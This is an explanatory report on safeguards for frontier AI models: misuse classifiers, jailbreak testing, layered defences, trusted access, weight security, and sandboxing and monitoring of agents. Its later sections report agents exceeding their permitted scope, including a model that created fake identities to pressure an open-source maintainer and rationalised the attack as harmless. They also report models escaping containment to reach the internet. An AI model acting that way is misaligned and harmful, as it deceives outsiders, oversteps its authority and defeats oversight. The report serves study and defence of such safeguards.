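# Safeguards for increasingly capable AI systems, and how assurance and standards could make them normal industry practice

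## What safeguards and guardrails are

An AI safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk of harm from an AI system's capabilities. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent and a control that keeps thieves away from the servers where the chatbot runs. The companies that build the most capable systems apply safeguards to each new model, mostly voluntarily and to their own design. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves are debating whether these safeguards are strong enough, whether outsiders can verify that, and whether outsiders can get every company to adopt them.

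### Frontier models and who builds them

A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this way. By this definition, a model stops being a frontier model as better ones arrive. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bases its threshold on computing power. It covers general models whose training took more than 10^26 elementary calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The two definitions can give different results, because an efficient developer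 might build a leading model with less computing power, and a model above the threshold stays above it even when it is outdated.

In December 2026 the leading developers, meaning the companies that train the models and decide on their release, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their order depends on the measure used. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows that model beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on most of the tests for which all three have scores. Google leads in blind votes by users of the Arena website. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows that Google's models held the top three places in that vote in late November, with Meta fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh. The best-placed Chinese developer, Moonshot, came 22nd, a little ahead of Alibaba and Zhipu. These votes measure what users like, which is only loosely related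 to what a model can do.

A model's capabilities are what matter for safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on loosely defined engineering problems while directing hundreds of subordinate AI agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them so that just opening a file let an attacker run commands on the underlying computer. Anthropic found in June 2026 that its Mythos models outperformed software built for protein work at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy needs that skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use it.

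### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". This definition is too broad because it includes measures that are meant to prevent harm but don't reduce anyone's risk of it. A stricter definition, based on effect, requires a safeguard to reduce risk by lowering the probability of some harm, its severity, or both.

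"Guardrail" is a less precise word because engineers and politicians use it for different things. To an engineer, a guardrail is a safeguard that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as a two-way filter between the user and the model. Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems, known as classifiers, check the traffic for signs of hacking, dangerous biology and a few other things. When they flag a request, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

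When politicians call for guardrails on AI, they usually mean rules for the companies. Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a document that sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their frontier models. This requirement is separate from the filters that check prompts, so a company can publish the document while its filters are poor, or run excellent filters without being legally required to.

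### Misuse, unintended actions and theft

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, and it already happens. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites cases in which lone attackers planned shootings and bombings with a model's help, terrorist groups used models in combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks.

A model can also do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to severe harm, and had new reason to after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems, and OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Bengio and colleagues use a wider category, "malfunctions", which also includes plain errors such as wrong medical advice. Most frontier safeguards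 address the narrower worry that a capable system will take an action nobody authorised.

Another risk is theft of a model's parameters, often called its weights, which are the numbers that training has set and that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and, as Anthropic explained in May 2025, can run it without any of the protections that surround the original. Theft is harmful mainly because it removes most of the defences against misuse at once. A rival can also partly reproduce a model without breaking in, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model to imitate the answers. Fable 5's classifiers also check for this.

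California's law covers both misuse and unauthorised action. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the possible causes include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

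These safeguards do not address some concerns about AI. Bengio and colleagues also discuss what they call systemic risks, such as the effect on jobs or people's growing dependence on machines for decisions. A filter has nothing to block in these cases, because each individual use may be harmless.

### Where safeguards can sit

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards by stage, from the choice of training data to tools that trace AI-made content after it has left the system. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) covers a wider range of measures, including the security of the model itself and staged release. These two sources and developers' past practice together give seven points at which someone can act.

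| Place | What the developer does there | Where it tends to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes harmful material so that the model never learns from it | Filters miss items in huge datasets and discard useful ones |
| Model training | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist known tricks | Attackers keep finding new tricks |
| Inputs and outputs | Runs filters that block or redirect dangerous exchanges | Filters cost computing power and interrupt legitimate work |
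| User access | Reserves the riskiest abilities for vetted users | Vetting can shut out honest users and let in a bad one |
| Monitoring | Watches for abuse by users and for unauthorised steps by the model | A harmful task can look innocent once a user splits it into pieces |
| Security | Limits who and what can reach the parameters | Well-resourced attackers and insiders are hard to stop |
| Company decisions | Delays training or release until protections are ready | The company bears the cost of waiting |

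The early and later rows involve different trade-offs. If a model never learned something, an attacker has no filter to get around, but nobody else can use that knowledge either. For some abilities that loss is too great, because the skill that makes a model good at writing software also makes it good at attacking software. Developers can more easily adjust measures around the finished model for different users. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, using the same underlying model for both. It released Fable to the public with its safeguards on, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted.

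Security gets less public attention than filters do, though Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls in May 2025. One of them limits the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold a model's parameters. A frontier model's parameters take up so much storage that copying them out requires a great deal of network traffic. An intruder who has already got in must therefore either send the files slowly, which gives people more time to notice, or send them quickly and trigger the system that blocks unusual traffic. Anthropic said these limits were preliminary and not yet as tight as it wanted.

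No developer relies on just one type of safeguard in the table. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual strategy as defence-in-depth, which means using several layers so that if one fails, another may still hold. This works to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. Theft of a model removes several layers at once, because the stolen copy runs without the developer's filters, access rules and monitoring.

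### Alignment, tests and promises

Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It is a property of the model, whereas a safeguard is something people do or install. OpenAI's safety framework blurs this distinction by listing "value alignment" as a safeguard against a misaligned model, alongside human and automated oversight, as passages in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show. The listing is defensible if "value alignment" is shorthand for the training that produces alignment, since that training is a measure people take and it lowers the risk when it succeeds.

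Alignment and safeguards are still worth distinguishing. If a model's tendencies come out wrong, any protection that depends on them fails, but an outside monitor may still stop the action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra follows this logic, treating alignment as the main defence against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. It also matters whose intentions the model serves. A model that faithfully carried out its user's wishes would be aligned with that user, even if it was helping them poison someone.

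A capability test measures how dangerous a model is but does not reduce the danger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and taking the test made it no less dangerous. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI assembled a newer set of 20, and while working on them the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI has begun reporting both to the software's maintainers, which lowers the risk in a way the test alone did not. The Hugging Face incident, which arose during a capability test, is evidence that testing can add to the danger. Developers still need these tests to find out which safeguards a model requires.

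Promises are easy to mistake for safeguards because companies tend to publish the two together. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers. All twelve committed to protective measures around released models, and nine stated conditions under which they would halt a release. Such a condition protects nobody until the company acts on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. That delay was a safeguard, while the policy provision behind it was a promise, though the delay might not have happened without it.

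### Three borderline cases

Some people count a clause in the terms of use that forbids customers to build weapons with a model as a safeguard. A conference checklist for researchers, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reprints, gives usage guidelines as an example of a safeguard, alongside access restrictions and safety filters. If safeguards are defined by their effect, the clause alone barely qualifies. It may deter a careless user, but someone willing to commit mass murder will also be willing to breach a contract. The clause can still give the developer grounds to close an account, which makes it part of how enforcement works, and the risk falls if the developer watches for violations and closes the accounts responsible.

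The second case is a model whose developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes its parameters for anyone to download. The refusal training gave some protection while the developer ran the model on its own servers, but after publication it depends on each downloader's choice to leave it in place. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that people had altered many published models to switch off the safeguards, and that fewer than 100 training examples can undo attempts to make a model unlearn harmful knowledge. Refusal training still stops people who lack the skill or interest to remove it, but it does little against a determined group. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to hold up better, because a downloader would have to add the knowledge rather than uncover it. The strength of a safeguard can therefore depend on how the model is released.

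Limiting a release to a few chosen partners is a safeguard, even though it changes nothing in the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got a model of the same class less than three months later, once Anthropic judged its new filters strong enough. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

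Judged by its effect, limiting a model's release to a chosen group of customers is a safeguard against misuse, and probably a strong one, since most would-be attackers cannot reach the model. However, defenders outside the group also have to wait for access. Limited release does much less about the other two dangers. A model can take an unauthorised action while a partner is using it, or inside the developer's own laboratory before any release, which is why OpenAI also applies its safeguards against such actions during development. Nor does limited release protect the model's parameters from someone who breaks into the servers.

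## How safeguards against misuse work

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes all of these protections, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that those against misuse are strong enough.

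Anthropic designed these measures to stop someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a biological weapon (the only kind the first filters covered) and needs the model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A safeguard can stop such an attacker without blocking every dangerous sentence, as long as it prevents the model from helping reliably over a long project. Anthropic therefore did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

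### One request, layer by layer

Suppose this person asks the model how to carry out a difficult step in producing a pathogen. The first obstacle is that Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests, so a plain question gets a refusal. Refusal training is much weaker against a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. In 2025, anyone could find effective universal jailbreaks online for most models protected only by refusal training.

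The request also has to pass an input classifier, which checks the prompt and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic also trains this classifier to catch prompts that ask for a disguised answer. If the prompt gets through, an output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. This way, ordinary users don't have to wait for a check of the finished text.

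Both classifiers run outside the model, so they still run when an attacker overcomes the model's refusals. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic made this point about Fable 5 after a researcher shared what looked like dangerous outputs. The company concluded that some of them had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

Developers can't take back a harmful answer that gets past every filter, but they can make the next one harder to get. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over stored conversations, which shows how often the live filters fail and sometimes exposes a new jailbreak. Developers can also ban an account that repeatedly attempts attacks. A ban interrupts the attacker, but they may return under another name or with a stolen key, the password that lets software use a model.

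Some jailbreaks never show up in the developer's records, so Anthropic also pays people to report them. Its bug bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on quality. A skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour at the maximum bounty. Outside contractors also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked customer keys.

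Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to write many variations of it and trains a new classifier on them. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. However, the new classifier also blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

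In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and the company suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block an attack that nobody had yet reported.

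Anthropic always expected some jailbreaks to succeed. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is good protection against an attacker who needs steady help for months, but much poorer protection if someone can get a usable plan in one afternoon and carry it out without the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no confident view of how likely the second case was.

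### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written list of rules, or constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted topics include listing common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples could learn to block chemistry in general.

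The researchers then use a language model without refusal training to write thousands of questions and answers for both the harmful and harmless categories. They translate and rephrase these examples and add known styles of jailbreak, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content however it is worded. Another model generates new attacks for the training set. Finally, the researchers add a large pool of harmless text and train ordinary language models as classifiers to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

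Each training example for the output classifier has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. The classifier has to predict that label at every token from the text so far, and training penalises it for each wrong prediction. It therefore learns to raise its estimate early in a dangerous answer, when the answer can still be stopped before it is complete. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and trains the classifier again.

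### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six in detail similar to that model's.

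The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. It refused an additional 0.38% of real user traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000-hour result came from the prototype, so the 2025 results don't show that a single system combined that robustness with these modest increases in refusals and computing power.

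Classifiers for chemical weapons did less well in a later public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their answers usually had less detail than an unprotected model's, although Anthropic says this was probably in large part because testers moved on once they had a passing score.

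*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixes a weakness in the older design, which checked questions and answers separately and so could miss an answer that looks harmless on its own but is dangerous when read with the question. The new classifier checks the two together. This takes more computation, so a much lighter test, called a linear probe, runs first. The probe multiplies numbers that the main model already computes while writing by learned weights, then turns the sum into a probability of harm. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the full classifier, and the final score combines both results.

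This system needed 3.5% of the older one's extra computing power. During a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% in 2025. But the researchers' own copy of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk flaw, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions. No attack got it to answer all eight in half the usual detail. Tests of the older design had found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. However, a single flaw is weak evidence that the new system is more resistant to attack. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time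 by chance. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic has since widened its filters. With Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to flag most requests about biology and chemistry, because it decided that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions might no longer be enough. Outside testers working for a bounty found no universal jailbreak for the hacking filters in over 1,000 hours, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

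When Fable's filters flag a request, an older fallback model answers it instead, and attackers can jailbreak that model too. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful jailbreak was on the fallback model. Diverting requests still lowers the risk, because an attacker who jailbreaks only the fallback gets a weaker assistant. How much it lowers the risk depends on how dangerous the older model is.

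### The arithmetic of layers

Defence-in-depth can combine mediocre safeguards into a strong system. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, so that getting past one makes an attack no more likely to get past the next. Then only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get through all three.

Layers rarely fail independently, because an attack that gets past one filter often gets past a similar one. An attack's chance of getting through every layer is its chance of passing the first, multiplied by its chance of passing the second given that it passed the first, and so on. If the first layer stops 90% of attacks, the second stops only half of those that reach it, and the third stops 90% of the rest, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%, get through. That is five times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently, even though each layer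 might still stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. If the third layer also stops only half of the attacks that reach it, 2.5% get through.

A developer can gain more from adding a layer that fails differently than from adding another good copy of a layer it already has. Cunningham and colleagues found this when they compared a probe with separate classifiers. The probe had the same kind of training data but worked from the main model's internal numbers instead of the text. Its scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

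These percentages are averages over attacks, and an attacker can try again. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. But a project that needs 30 separate answers would take about 30,000 attempts on average, and monitoring has a good chance of detecting that many. This calculation no longer holds if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which makes later answers easier to get. Those answers may still take effort. In the public challenge, people who already had seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours to get the last. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

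### What the filters cost

Even when filters wrongly flag only one request in 2,000, the false alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles the prohibited kind. Fable 5's filters sent a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" to the weaker model, according to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said at launch that it had accepted overly broad filters in order to release the model sooner.

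Filters can also lower a model's performance on tasks outside the fields they are meant to cover. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes it to the cybersecurity filters affecting tasks unrelated to security.

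Anthropic has reduced these interruptions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). It still blocks most biology research, as well as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to find weaknesses by breaking into its systems. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocked requests can't confirm this, because it could result from either a more accurate filter or a more lenient one.

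Safeguards also cause delays. The public had to wait for a Mythos-class model because of them, and researchers whose work the filters block have to apply for an exemption and wait for a decision.

The loss of privacy affects every user, including those who never trigger a filter. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers who reach the models through another company's service. It says it needs the records to spot attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It also says that it won't train models on them and that it logs every time an employee looks at them. Those limits may not be enough for organisations in regulated industries, such as hospitals and banks. One specialist told SC Media that such organisations should check whether the retention fits their legal duties before using the models for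 sensitive work.

### Trusted access

Developers' main remedy for over-blocking is trusted access, giving a dangerous capability only to users they have vetted. Under Anthropic's 2025 scheme, an organisation could get an exemption from certain filters if it already had a relationship with the company and could show that it was legitimate, had basic security and had kept to the usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and could switch the filters back on.

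Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole model in April 2026, with the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). They were to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) also mentions banks among the partners. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations from 15 countries, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

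Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure makes sense when places are scarce, but it excludes small software firms and independent researchers, however honest they are. Even large organisations had to compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

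OpenAI runs a similar two-tier system and vets both organisations and individual security researchers, according to Axios. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the technology blogger Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and applying to Anthropic's equivalent. So people without a large company's backing can at least apply to both.

In August 2026 Anthropic began offering indirect use of Claude Mythos 5 to defenders it had not vetted for direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a software patch. Business customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs,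 and a person must approve each repair. They cannot ask Mythos for a working attack. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could also apply to use Mythos directly through Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Every exemption gives an attacker another way in. Someone could lie to pass the vetting or steal a trusted customer's key, which is one reason Anthropic imposes security requirements on these customers. Whoever grants exemptions also gains power over everyone who wants one. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models and gave some "trusted partners" early access to them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, told O'Brien that the order was vague about how the government would choose these partners.

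### Protecting the parameters

A stolen copy of the model runs without filters, monitoring or vetting, so weak security for the parameters limits how much misuse the other layers can prevent.

Under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, an employee who wants access to a model's parameters has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. An intruder who takes over one employee's account therefore doesn't automatically get the model. Staff computers run only approved programs, which stops simpler malicious software, and engineers have to sign changes to sensitive code cryptographically. Cloud companies that host the models have to apply equivalent controls. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

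Anthropic's limit on outgoing data could slow down a thief. If a model's files took up one terabyte, an intruder could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to keep parameters on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic built these defences to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the model's parameters. It excluded the outside groups because it expected an ASL-3 model to add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning looks weaker for 2026 models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had reason for concern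 about well-resourced malicious actors seeking the model's help with highly risky biological research.

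## How safeguards against a model's own actions work

Safeguards against misuse are designed for cases where a person wants to do harm and needs the model's help. An AI agent can also do harm that no person intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an agent as a model with tools that acts across many steps on its own. Given an ordinary task, such as repairing a program or collecting data from websites, an agent may spend hours choosing hundreds of commands, web requests and messages that nobody reads in advance. If it can't finish the task in the expected way, it may take a step its user never wanted.

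Misuse filters can miss such a step because they check whether text is dangerous in itself. Filling in a web form is harmless in most tasks, but it does damage when the form goes to the wrong organisation or contains something false. A filter can't detect that without information about what the agent's task allows. Before an agent starts, developers therefore have to decide what it may do and build limits that still hold when it tries something else.

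### Permissions and sealed environments

The simplest limit is to give the agent less access. The technology writer Kezia Jungco recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. An agent that summarises customer complaints has to read them, but it doesn't need to delete them or send email. Permissions work less well against an agent that is good at hacking, because it may find a way into a system it has no password for.

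Developers train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model, which runs elsewhere. Testers should check this before every test. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

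Anthropic wrote these rules after three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the test environment, and a configuration error had given it internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

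Under one of the new rules, testers should write limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The prompts in the July incidents used a description, which the configuration error made false. A model that is given such a prompt and then finds the internet working may mistake real websites for part of the exercise. An instruction still applies when the network settings are wrong.

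### Monitoring, approval and halting

Logs let a developer find out later what an agent did. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The logs made this investigation possible, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

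Real-time monitoring can prevent harmful actions. During its tests, Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the system blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it covered, though the figure varied a lot between workloads.

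A developer can also require a person to approve certain steps, as Jungco suggests for code changes and messages to outsiders. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of an agent that works alone for hours, so it makes sense to reserve approval for steps that are hard to undo. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

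Finally, someone has to be able to halt a running job, and the halt has to work without the agent's cooperation. Even a perfect halt can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

### The UK test in July

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test 122 times, using seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

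In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

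AISI had left the internet open, so no agent had to break out of a sandbox to reach it. The institute had judged this acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, errors in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. Those errors can't fully explain the behaviour, since other agents had the instructions they needed and still exceeded that scope.

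AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access. It is adding finer network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

Clear instructions would probably have helped, but AISI's later experiments suggest they would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary and let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part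 in the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That 88% reduction is large, but it leaves too many attacks for an instruction to be the only safeguard. A model might give limits more weight in ordinary use, where they usually appear in the original instructions rather than in a summary.

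Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. It argued this partly from the project's instruction file for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from a drive to complete the task, though they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

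### OpenAI's September pause

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had already strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were not enough.

During a training task on 20 September that involved searching the web, a research model was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. A gap in the network filters let it reach a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After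 a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did detect the breach, but this helped little until a person or an automated system stopped the job. OpenAI ended the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of those models with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

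OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the new containment, according to its October paper, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI now runs these tests continually. They are part of a set of safeguards for research, internal use and public release that the company described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

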